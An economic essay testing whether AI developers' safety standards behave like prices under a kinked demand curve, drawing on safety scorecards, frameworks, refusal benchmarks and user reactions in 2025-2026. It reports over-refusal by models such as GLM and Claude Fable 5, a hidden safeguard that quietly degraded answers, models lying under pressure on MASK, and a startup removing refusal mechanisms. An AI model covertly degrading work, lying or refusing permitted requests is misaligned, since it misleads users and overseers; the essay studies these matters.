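If *H* isn't too high, developers match a rival's safety cut but not a safety increase, for the same reasons that firms match price cuts but not price rises. Suppose there are only two developers, each with an *H* of 4.5, and one lowers its safety by a point. The other loses 500,000 customers, worth 5, if it does nothing, but ends up only 1.5 worse off if it follows, so it follows. If the first developer had raised its safety by a point instead, the other would have gained 5 by ignoring the move and 1.5 by copying it, so it would have ignored it.

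This holds for any *H* below 8. Above 8, a developer would rather lose the customers than loosen its standards to match a rival, and it would follow a rival that tightened because it wanted to tighten anyway.

Following the loosening gains the second developer 3.5, from −5 to −1.5, but it would also have gained 3.5 by loosening first if the other hadn't responded. The argument's weakness is that it therefore needs the developer to believe that a first move provokes a response and that catching up doesn't. People do often see the two differently, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

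*The Kinked Demand Model and the Stability of Cooperation*, a longer version of Currarini and Marini's argument, shows that the asymmetric response is rational when the players' choices are strategic complements, meaning that when one player lowers its level, the others find it more profitable to lower theirs. Prices often work this way. In the safety example, however, a developer's gain from removing a point doesn't depend on how strict its rivals are, so something outside the example has to make the choices complements. One possibility is that courts and journalists judge a developer against its competitors. Being lax would then hurt a developer less once everyone else was lax, and *H* would fall whenever a rival loosened its standards.

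Misuse could have a similar effect in the other direction. *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) models banks that decide how carefully to screen borrowers. When one bank becomes stricter, the applicants it rejects try other banks, which then have more reason to become stricter too. Similarly, if people whose dangerous requests one AI model refuses take them to another, the second developer's *H* rises. Rivals would then be more likely to match a tightening, which would narrow the band, although in the example a rival's *H* would have to rise from 4.5 to above 8 before the rival tightened for this reason alone.

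Bhaskar's objection to the price theory also applies here. A developer could raise its standard by a point as an experiment and reverse the change if nobody followed. Its rivals would know this, and at an *H* of 4.5 they would rather all be stricter than all return to the old standard, so they should follow. The developer risks little if it can reverse a refusal setting within days, but it risks a lot if the users who left don't come back.

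Banks are a useful comparison because their lending standards are also a precaution that some customers dislike. *The April 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (Federal Reserve, 2026) covers 64 domestic banks in the first quarter of the year. Among banks that had eased their standards or terms for business loans, at least half, on balance, cited more aggressive competition from other lenders as an important reason. Banks that had tightened mostly cited the economic outlook, problems in particular industries and a lower tolerance for risk. This looks like *u* above *p*, with competition pushing standards down and worry about losses pushing them up. But we can't tell from the answers whether a bank was copying a specific rival or trying to get ahead of one.

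Political scientists have tested the asymmetry more directly, on American states that compete for investment. If states fear losing business to laxer neighbours, they should relax their environmental enforcement when competitors are laxer and do nothing when competitors are stricter. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) found this pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules. But *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky 2007) describes an earlier study that found the opposite. In that study, Fredriksson and Millimet measured strictness by manufacturers' spending on pollution control, and found that states responded to competitors that had started out stricter but not to those that had started out laxer.

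Konisky's main study, *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), examined enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States both raised and lowered their enforcement in response to their competitors. He then checked whether the states most vulnerable to competition, such as those with small or slow-growing economies, were more likely to join a race to the bottom. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest.

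More recently, Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of surface-mining and air-pollution enforcement and found robust evidence of the asymmetry. This makes it more plausible that competitors match lax standards more readily than strict ones. The earlier disagreement is still a reason for caution, since the answer seems to depend on what researchers measure and when. Moving a factory to another state is also far harder than switching chatbots, so states may face less pressure than developers.

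A pattern like the one Fredriksson and Millimet found would remove the standstill. Suppose users dislike strictness, but rivals match every tightening and ignore every loosening. At an *H* of 4.5, a developer would then gain 1.5 by tightening and 3.5 by loosening, so it would have a reason to move in either direction.

### If users prefer a stricter model

Some precautions attract customers, contrary to the assumption so far that strictness drives them away. A company may pay more for a model that won't leak its documents, and a parent may choose one that is careful with children. In these cases *a* is negative, because the developer gains customers by tightening its standards.

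If the numbers in the example change sign, a developer gains 600,000 customers by adding a point alone and 100,000 if everyone adds one. Tightening then attracts customers, as a price cut does. Rivals have reason to match it and to ignore a loosening, so *p* is 1 and *u* is 0. Tightening is worthwhile if *H* is above −1 + 2 = 1. Loosening is worthwhile only if *H* is below −6 + 2 = −4, which would mean the precaution did more harm than good.

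At an *H* of 4.5, every developer tightens its standard and gains 3.5, even though all the others tighten too. The model therefore predicts that standards will rise together. If *H* is again 12 minus the standard, they stop rising at 11, where a developer would only break even by adding another point. Developers would stay at a lower standard only if their expectations or costs were different.

The AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe has suggested thinking of "safety" as what remains after setting aside the parts that also improve a product's performance. Competition already rewards the parts that help a developer win customers. On this definition, the joint rise in standards isn't about safety, and the kink matters only for precautions that customers don't want or don't notice. The definition is useful because a single model can have both kinds of precaution. Its developer might become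 stricter about protecting a customer's files but laxer about questions on dangerous chemistry, and an average of the two would hide both changes.

Users' preferences may also depend on how strict the shared standard is. People who find a strict model annoying might stop trusting a very lax one, especially at work. If *a* turns negative once standards fall far enough, developers will stop lowering them together at that point, even if they care little about the harm their models do to others.

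### Refusals, evaluation time and red-teaming

The three parts of the standard need different numbers. Refusal strictness fits the kinked demand model best, because users notice it immediately and rivals can measure it by sending the same requests to each AI model. Its direct cost may be small, since an AI model that refuses more needn't cost more to run. With *c* at 0 and the other numbers unchanged, the band under full asymmetry runs from 1 to 6.

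A developer that evaluates its model for longer loses customers only if they know or suspect that a better model is available elsewhere. A developer that is well ahead can test for an extra month and lose few customers, while one that is slightly behind might lose many, so *a* could differ widely between two developers considering the same delay.

Red-teaming is the poorest fit. Users may notice the fixes or a delay, but they rarely know how many hours a developer has spent attacking its own model. If *ma* is only 0.5 and *mb* 0.1, with *c* still at 2, the band runs from 2.1 to 2.5, and small changes in cost would move the standard.

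Rivals eventually notice a secret discount because it wins customers, but a developer that secretly cuts its red-teaming wins none, so its rivals have nothing to notice. The cut still saves the direct cost, so it is worth making whenever *H* is less than *c*. The kink therefore doesn't deter a developer from cutting precautions that nobody outside the company can observe.

### Five tests

The kinked demand curve should fit AI safety standards if the following five statements are true. The statements about matching matter most, because standards could also stay the same for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a law or the difficulty of changing them.

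1. **Standards are shared and stable.** Leading developers should apply similar levels of precaution and keep to them for long periods. A steady gap between two developers would fit the model less well than equality, and a continuing slide or climb would mean that *H* lies outside the band.
2. **Tightening loses customers.** A developer that becomes stricter alone should lose users to its rivals, and lose more of them than it would if everyone became stricter together. Complaints aren't enough, because users who complain may stay.
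3. **Rivals match loosening.** When one developer loosens, the others should follow because it did so. Two developers that loosen after the same election or court ruling may only be reacting to the same event.
4. **Rivals don't match tightening.** When one developer tightens alone, the others should leave their standards where they are. If they follow about as often as they follow a loosening, the band is narrow or absent.
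5. **Small changes in the cost of safety leave the standard unmoved.** A developer should keep its standard when testing becomes somewhat cheaper or more expensive, and change it only after a large shift. If standards follow every change in cost, there is no kink worth speaking of.

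## Do AI developers' safety standards in fact sit at a shared level and stay there?

AI developers' safety standards are similar in outline but differ widely in level, and the written ones have changed several times since early 2025. A developer's standard can mean what it promises, what it does before releasing a model, or how the model then behaves. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, just as a firm can give discounts without changing its list prices.

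### Safety scorecards

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Up to 3 June 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, test results and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged each company's grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

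Anthropic scored highest (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). The other five scored below 1: the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), Elon Musk's xAI (0.65) and the French company Mistral (0.33). Google DeepMind's score is slightly closer to Anthropic's than to Meta's, so if there is a shared standard, probably only the top three share it. This is consistent with the kinked demand curve, because a developer only needs to watch the rivals its customers might switch to.

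The top three are closest in risk assessment, where each got a C+. All three run structured tests for dangerous abilities, work with outside testers and pay people who find ways around their safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on five biology questions. None of the nine companies, including these three, ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help a person cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F in risk assessment.

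Developers with equal grades for risk assessment can still differ in effort, because none of the 37 indicators measures how long a developer tests a model before release or how many hours it spends on red-teaming. The most detailed scorecard therefore doesn't show whether developers are at the same level on these two of the three parts of the safety standard.

The graders' views may also have affected the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the scoring penalizes companies that let anyone download their models, since customers can add their own safety controls. A strict panel might lower every company's score, and the penalty Mistral describes might explain part of its own. Neither would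 easily explain the differences among the top three companies, none of which lets people download its best models.

### What developers promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025. Of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, while the other four have only signed general commitments.

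The five published frameworks address much the same dangers. All of them cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control or speeds up its own development. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks also include AI that manipulates people on a large scale.

Developers differ more on how bad a harm has to be to count as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. One of Anthropic's two documents, written to comply with the law, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, close to the figures in California's AI law. Google DeepMind gives no number. Developers therefore haven't settled on a common figure, but we can't tell from these definitions who is strictest, because they don't trigger the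 same safeguards.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, followed by Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 16. The median was 18, and the lowest score was 8. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 51.

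Anthropic's and OpenAI's total scores are one point apart, but the companies' scores on individual criteria differ more. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35 and Google DeepMind 11. On how precisely the frameworks describe the security each level of danger requires, Google DeepMind scored 75 and OpenAI 10. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar totals but have made different promises, which one would not expect if each were copying the other.

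The two scorecards also rank developers differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' study but much lower in the index. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because they scored only written commitments, while other assessments also count things like safety research.

### What the models refuse

Refusals can be compared more directly, because researchers can send the same requests to every model. The Future of Life Institute collected results from May 2026 for all of the nine companies it covers except Meta. The table shows three of the tests.

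| Model | Harmful requests refused (AIR-Bench) | XSTest score (1 is best) | Hazardous virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 86% | 0.94 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 93% | 0.94 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 77% | 0.75 | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 77% | 0.96 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 0.90 | 0% |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 94% | 0.46 | 2% |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba Cloud) | 86% | 0.97 | 0.5% |
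| Mistral Large | 40% | 0.94 | 0% |

AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests across 314 kinds of risk, from surveillance to defamation. All the models except Mistral's refused between 77 and 94 per cent of them. Gemini's true figure is probably higher than 77, because the model scored between 81 and 85 per cent in each of the test's four parts. The top three developers may therefore be within about ten points of each other, which is the best evidence so far for a shared level of strictness.

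XSTest, which measures how well a model balances helpfulness and harmlessness, is the closest the index has to a test of over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. Claude and GPT-5.5 have the same score. GLM's low score probably reflects over-refusal, since GLM refused more of AIR-Bench than any other model. But GPT-5.5 refused almost as much of AIR-Bench and scored far better on XSTest, so a model can be strict without refusing many harmless requests. This matters for the kinked demand explanation, which depends on strictness putting users off.

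Experts judged that a model should refuse the virology questions because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. The index labels its figures a refusal rate but treats lower figures as better, so they are presumably the share of questions each model answered. The table subtracts them from 100. Claude refused more than half of these questions, GPT-5.5 about a sixth and Gemini almost none. Grok refused nearly as many as Claude, although xAI has one of the lowest overall scores in the index. In addition to the model's own refusals, developers can block dangerous questions with separate filters.

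The three leading developers therefore seem to agree on ordinary harmful requests and disagree on some of the most dangerous ones. The kink could explain this pattern. Few customers ask how to work with dangerous viruses, so a developer that refuses such questions loses little business whatever its rivals do. The band in which its standard does not change is then narrow, and its own harm cost largely determines how strict the standard is. Ordinary requests affect more customers, so rivals' behaviour should matter more there. However, developers might also treat ordinary requests alike because they train their models with the same public tests in mind.

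Refusal rates also mean less for models that anyone can download. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral release their best models this way, without protection against further training that removes the refusals. Z.ai's GLM refused the largest share of AIR-Bench prompts, but users can train it to refuse fewer.

### The July 2026 review

Reviewers for the same July index named four leading companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the full report, the second phrase comes from one reviewer and refers to Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on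 what competitors do.

The review names companies but doesn't count individual changes, so it doesn't show how many commitments got weaker or stronger. It also covers more than the six months since the previous edition. One of its examples is OpenAI's framework, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards if competitors behave differently. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change.

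Other parts of the frameworks grew stronger. Google DeepMind's update covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta published more detail on how it identifies risks and added provisions on loss of control. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta and xAI with "meaningful steps" towards structured frameworks and reported that more companies were testing for extreme risks. Between 2024 and 2026, then, developers committed to looking for more dangers but weakened their commitments on how they would respond to any they found.

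Most of the overall grades that changed went down. Since December 2025, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Meta had risen from D to D+, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud had kept their grades. Changes in the scoring may explain part of the decline, since the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer had joined the panel.

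Policies on military use also changed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still refuses to allow some uses, including domestic surveillance. The four rivals moved a long way in the same direction, but the prospect of government contracts could have led each to do so independently.

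Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They complained that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* concludes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now has a robust commitment not to release a model it considers highly dangerous. The three leaders share a level on this point, but they reached it by giving up earlier promises.

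They still support pauses in principle. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would want rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. A developer inside the kink's band would take the same position, as in the earlier example.

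### Promises and practice

A developer can also loosen its standard without changing its written framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the dashboard.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It also admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi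 Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

The same month, Google released an updated version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update makes a model materially better. When asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson first replied that the earlier evaluations still applied, then added that Google had run more and found the model safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher thinks this suggests that users had already been using the new model.

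xAI moved its promise and its practice in opposite directions. In August 2025 it published a fuller framework with a clear limit, under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. In the May 2026 results, Grok 4.3 scored 48.3, again just inside the limit, while GPT-5.5 scored 9.9 and Gemini 53.8. So xAI's models ended up close to the limit it had written for itself and far from OpenAI's level.

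These cases show that published frameworks are an unreliable guide to what companies actually do, but they don't show how often companies break their promises, and Gallagher doesn't give a total. Watchtower looks for changes and violations, so a developer that quietly did more than it had promised probably wouldn't appear there.

### The result of the first test

Developers' written promises fail the first of the five tests, which was whether standards are shared and stable. The four companies named in the July review all now promise less about pausing than they once did. This change is compatible with the kinked demand curve, because a large enough rise in cost moves a standard even when there is a kink, and a pledge to pause costs a developer almost nothing while its models are far from the danger threshold but a great deal once they are close. However, the change gives no reason to think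 that a kink had been holding the promises in place.

The evidence that developers' safety practices stay at a shared level is mixed. The top three developers test their models in similar ways, but the available comparisons leave out how much time and effort they put in. The models' behaviour comes closest to showing a shared and stable standard, at least for ordinary harmful requests, but one set of results from May 2026 can't show whether refusal rates are stable. That would require running the same tests on several generations of each developer's models.

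## How do users respond to safety, and how does that differ from their response to price?

Users complain loudly about refusals, but there is little evidence that many leave because of one. In early 2026, large numbers of people even signed up with a developer that had refused to drop a restriction, which is the opposite of what the kinked demand curve assumes. Users' response to price is easier to see.

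### How readily users switch

The kink depends on customers moving to a rival when one developer's product gets worse. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied switching on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models from competing companies. He tracked daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025 and checked whether rivals lost business when a strong new model came out.

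Users mostly didn't switch developers when a new model came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet less, but their use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta didn't obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without visibly taking business from any rival. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also stayed popular at $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test. So users don't simply move to whichever model is best for the money. But total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold in the three months studied, so a rival could have missed out on new users without losing existing ones.

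*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compared models' prices with their usage in a far larger sample from the same marketplace, covering more than 100 trillion tokens. A price 10 per cent lower was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. At that elasticity, a developer could double its price and lose only about 4 per cent of its usage.

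This is almost certainly too low, because it compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better. Suppose one model costs twice as much as another but is so much more useful that people use both equally. The comparison would show no effect of price, even if raising the price of either one alone would drive away half its users. Fradkin points out that measuring the response to price requires observing a change in a single model's price.

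A survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) comes closer, although its price change was hypothetical. It collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 30 said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools altogether.

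So 24 of the 69 would leave OpenAI if it raised its price alone. If every developer raised prices together, the 14 would have no cheaper developer to switch to, and perhaps only the 10 would leave. These two numbers are the price equivalents of *a* and *b* in the earlier model of strictness. Losing 35 per cent of paying users to a 25 per cent price rise implies an elasticity of about 1.4, more than twenty times the figure from the OpenRouter comparison. This estimate may be too high, since people can tell a researcher they would switch without having to do it.

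The survey had no matching question about strictness, so we don't know how many of the 69 would leave if ChatGPT refused more requests. When it asked what frustrated people most, 26 of the 170 who answered complained of censorship, which included refusals of legitimate requests and blocked creative writing. Only made-up facts bothered more people (38). ChatGPT and Claude drew a disproportionate share of the censorship complaints but also had the highest average satisfaction, at 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5, so their users evidently liked the products despite finding refusals annoying.

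### What one refusal costs a developer

Multi-homing means using several competing services at once. Of the 170 people who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers about which chatbots they used, 82 per cent used at least two and 53 per cent used three or more. The sample leans heavily towards enthusiasts, so the general public probably multi-homes less. Businesses also multi-home. Fradkin looked at two popular coding apps and two chat apps on OpenRouter, and found that users of all four relied on a mix of models.

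Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests, of which the model refuses three. She pastes those three into another chatbot that she already uses and keeps her subscription. The developer still receives $20 and saves the cost of three answers. If she paid by the token instead, she would still be a customer, and the developer would lose about 1 per cent of her spending.

A price rise, by contrast, applies to everything the subscriber does, so she can't avoid it by taking three requests elsewhere. A small increase in strictness might therefore lose a developer almost no customers, while a small increase in price loses some straight away.

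Multi-homing also makes it easier for a subscriber to cancel if refusals become too common in her work, because she already has an account with a rival and knows how its model behaves. Among 45 Claude users in the survey, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude. Awan and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been looking for a replacement. A developer that watched only its subscriber numbers could miss that a subscriber was leaving, because she would move her requests to a rival before she cancelled.

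### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

The best-documented user reaction to tighter safeguards followed Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to need new classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions but affected most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would catch harmless requests.

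Users complained at once. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported. Anthropic then suspended the model while it was under US export restrictions. When Anthropic relaunched it, the company added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes Reddit users who found that the filters blocked much of their software work. A lawyer writing for the law firm Steptoe had seen bland patent questions trigger the safeguards because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and thought this happened more easily after the relaunch.

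Complaints like these don't count towards the second test. The nearest thing to evidence of lost business comes from Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different developers' models. He told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). But his users can move requests between models more easily than most, and a routing company benefits when customers spread their requests around. His remark also fits the example of the subscriber above, since users can rely less on Claude without giving it up.

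Anthropic's design probably reduced the losses further. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that in the Claude apps, the weaker model answers a flagged request in the same conversation, with a notice of the switch. The user can go back to Fable 5 at any time. So the refused request often goes to another of Anthropic's models instead of a rival's. Businesses that connect their software directly to the model have to set up this switch themselves, and until they do, a flagged request is refused.

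One safeguard originally made Fable 5 give worse answers, without telling users, when it detected someone working on certain kinds of advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in the long technical document that accompanied the model, and the disclosure caused more anger than the visible refusals. The company apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. According to a company statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic had preferred a hidden safeguard because it could be narrower and quicker to build, with very few false positives.

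A company can't hide a price rise in this way, because customers see the bill. Sweezy's secret discount lets a firm avoid its rivals' reaction. A developer that secretly tightens its safety standards instead avoids its users' reaction, until someone finds out. In the kinked demand model, this would let a developer become stricter alone without losing users. Fable 5 suggests that a developer can then lose more goodwill when the change is discovered than it would have lost by refusing openly.

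Anthropic's subscribers also complained about price that summer. The company had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans and charge for it separately. The Decoder reported that it postponed the change until 19 July, probably because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was cheaper and came with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Anthropic then kept the model permanently in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, also credits competition from OpenAI.

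The safeguards took longer to change. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Axios reported on 1 September that some users could also expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic might have made these changes even if no customers had threatened to leave, because it had promised at launch to narrow the safeguards as soon as it could.

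### Demand for unrestricted models

If strict safeguards drive users away, some of those users should move to companies with looser ones. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, sells AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes how the company removed the mechanism that produces refusals from GLM-5.3, one of Z.ai's downloadable models. Abliteration advertises the modified model for hacking and security-testing work that other models decline, though it still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Wright thinks the company is targeting developers annoyed by safeguards such as Anthropic's. The launch shows that somebody expects demand for such a product, but it is little evidence of how many people will buy it.

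About 52 per cent of the tokens processed by downloadable models on OpenRouter were for roleplay and similar creative uses. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this partly to lighter content filters. The share of all OpenRouter roleplay handled by closed models such as Claude and GPT fell from about 70 per cent in May 2025 to about 42 per cent by late 2025.

This may be users leaving strict models for permissive ones, but the downloadable models were also much cheaper, easier to customise and improving fast. The data recorded which model people chose and the broad category of their requests, but not the requests themselves, so it was impossible to tell whether a refusal came before a switch. About 15 per cent of roleplay tokens fell under adult content, where filters probably matter most. The rest of the roleplay use could have moved for other reasons. Total use was also rising, so a model's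 use could grow even as its share fell.

Some users choose a chatbot for its content policy. Awan and colleagues asked people to rate nine possible reasons for using a chatbot, and content policy was the top-rated reason only among users of xAI's Grok. Only 26 Grok users answered, so this is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether Grok gave them the content policy they wanted. In the May 2026 refusal tests described earlier, a newer Grok model refused as many ordinary harmful requests as Gemini did. If Grok was already that strict in late 2025, its users were responding to its reputation for permissiveness rather than to how often it refused.

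How much business a developer loses by adding a restriction depends on who its customers are. More than 80 per cent of Claude's use on OpenRouter was for programming and technology, and hardly any was roleplay. Anthropic can therefore refuse to write erotica and lose little business, but a classifier that interrupts debugging affects the main thing its customers pay for. A company with many roleplay users, such as DeepSeek, would be in the opposite position.

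### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, the government ended its contract with the company and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

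The next day Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The market research firm Sensor Tower told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time. By the end of the following week, Anthropic reported more than a million new sign-ups a day.

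OpenAI seems to have lost some users after announcing its partnership with the Department of Defense. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* gives Sensor Tower figures for the day after the announcement, when ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 13 per cent and uninstalls rose by 295 per cent, to almost four times the usual number. The number of users lost could still be small, but we can't calculate it without knowing how many people usually uninstall the app in a day.

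Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60 per cent since the start of the year. Most of that period came before the public dispute, so the dispute can explain only part of the growth. Neither this figure nor the others from the time show how many users were paying subscribers. Downloading a free app takes little effort, and someone who does so to show support may keep using ChatGPT. Axios noted at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

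Even so, people moved in the opposite direction to the one the kinked demand curve assumes: towards the company that had kept a restriction and away from one they thought had given way. In the earlier model this makes *a* negative, and competition for these users would push standards up.

The government and its contractors responded in the opposite way. OpenAI's replacement deal was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic also lost large partnerships with defence contractors. About 830,000 people would have to pay $20 a month for a year to bring in $200 million. If a million people signed up each day, that would be roughly one in eight of a week's new users. So the surge could plausibly have made up for the contract alone, but only if an unusually large share of the new users started paying and stayed.

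The restrictions in dispute were also unusual because they did not affect ordinary users' work. The people who downloaded Claude that weekend were not planning to run autonomous weapons with it. But users complained when Fable 5 interrupted their own work that June. People may well approve of strictness only when it applies to others, in which case the Pentagon episode is weak evidence of how users respond to refusals in general.

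The episode also shows that users' attention to safety is selective. In the same week, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge discussed earlier. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* noted that the change was "buried among the news" of the dispute. Dropping the pledge was arguably the bigger change in Anthropic's safety standard, but it didn't stop Claude from reaching the top of the charts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company had the same red lines as Anthropic. The two companies' stated limits were therefore hard to tell apart, and many users chose the company that had visibly suffered for its limits.

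### Testing time and monitoring

Users don't see how long a developer tests a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. ChatGPT users couldn't have noticed this change from the product, except perhaps by seeing new models arrive sooner.

More recent evidence doesn't include a comparable number of days, but it shows what happens when a developer is in a hurry. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and had accepted overly broad safeguards to do so. A classifier that can tell a dangerous biology question from a student's homework takes longer to build than one that flags nearly all biology. Two more months of work removed about 85 per cent of the biology interventions. If Anthropic had done that work before the launch, users would have waited two months longer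 for a model that rarely bothered them.

Evaluation time and refusal strictness are linked, because a developer can make up for a shorter evaluation with stricter refusals. Users then experience the rush as over-refusal. Their complaints in June were partly about how early the model had come out, although hardly anyone would have said so or asked for a later release.

A developer can also lose customers by taking longer to release a model. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked how many people kept using a model after first trying it. About 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later. They think the first model to solve a problem keeps the customers who had that problem. If so, a developer that tests for two more months might lose its most loyal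 future users to a competitor that releases first.

Early users may be more committed people who would also have stayed with a model released two months later. Fradkin's results also suggest that few of a developer's existing customers leave for rivals' new models. A delay probably hurts a developer's growth more than its current business, and in a market growing this fast, the growth may be worth more.

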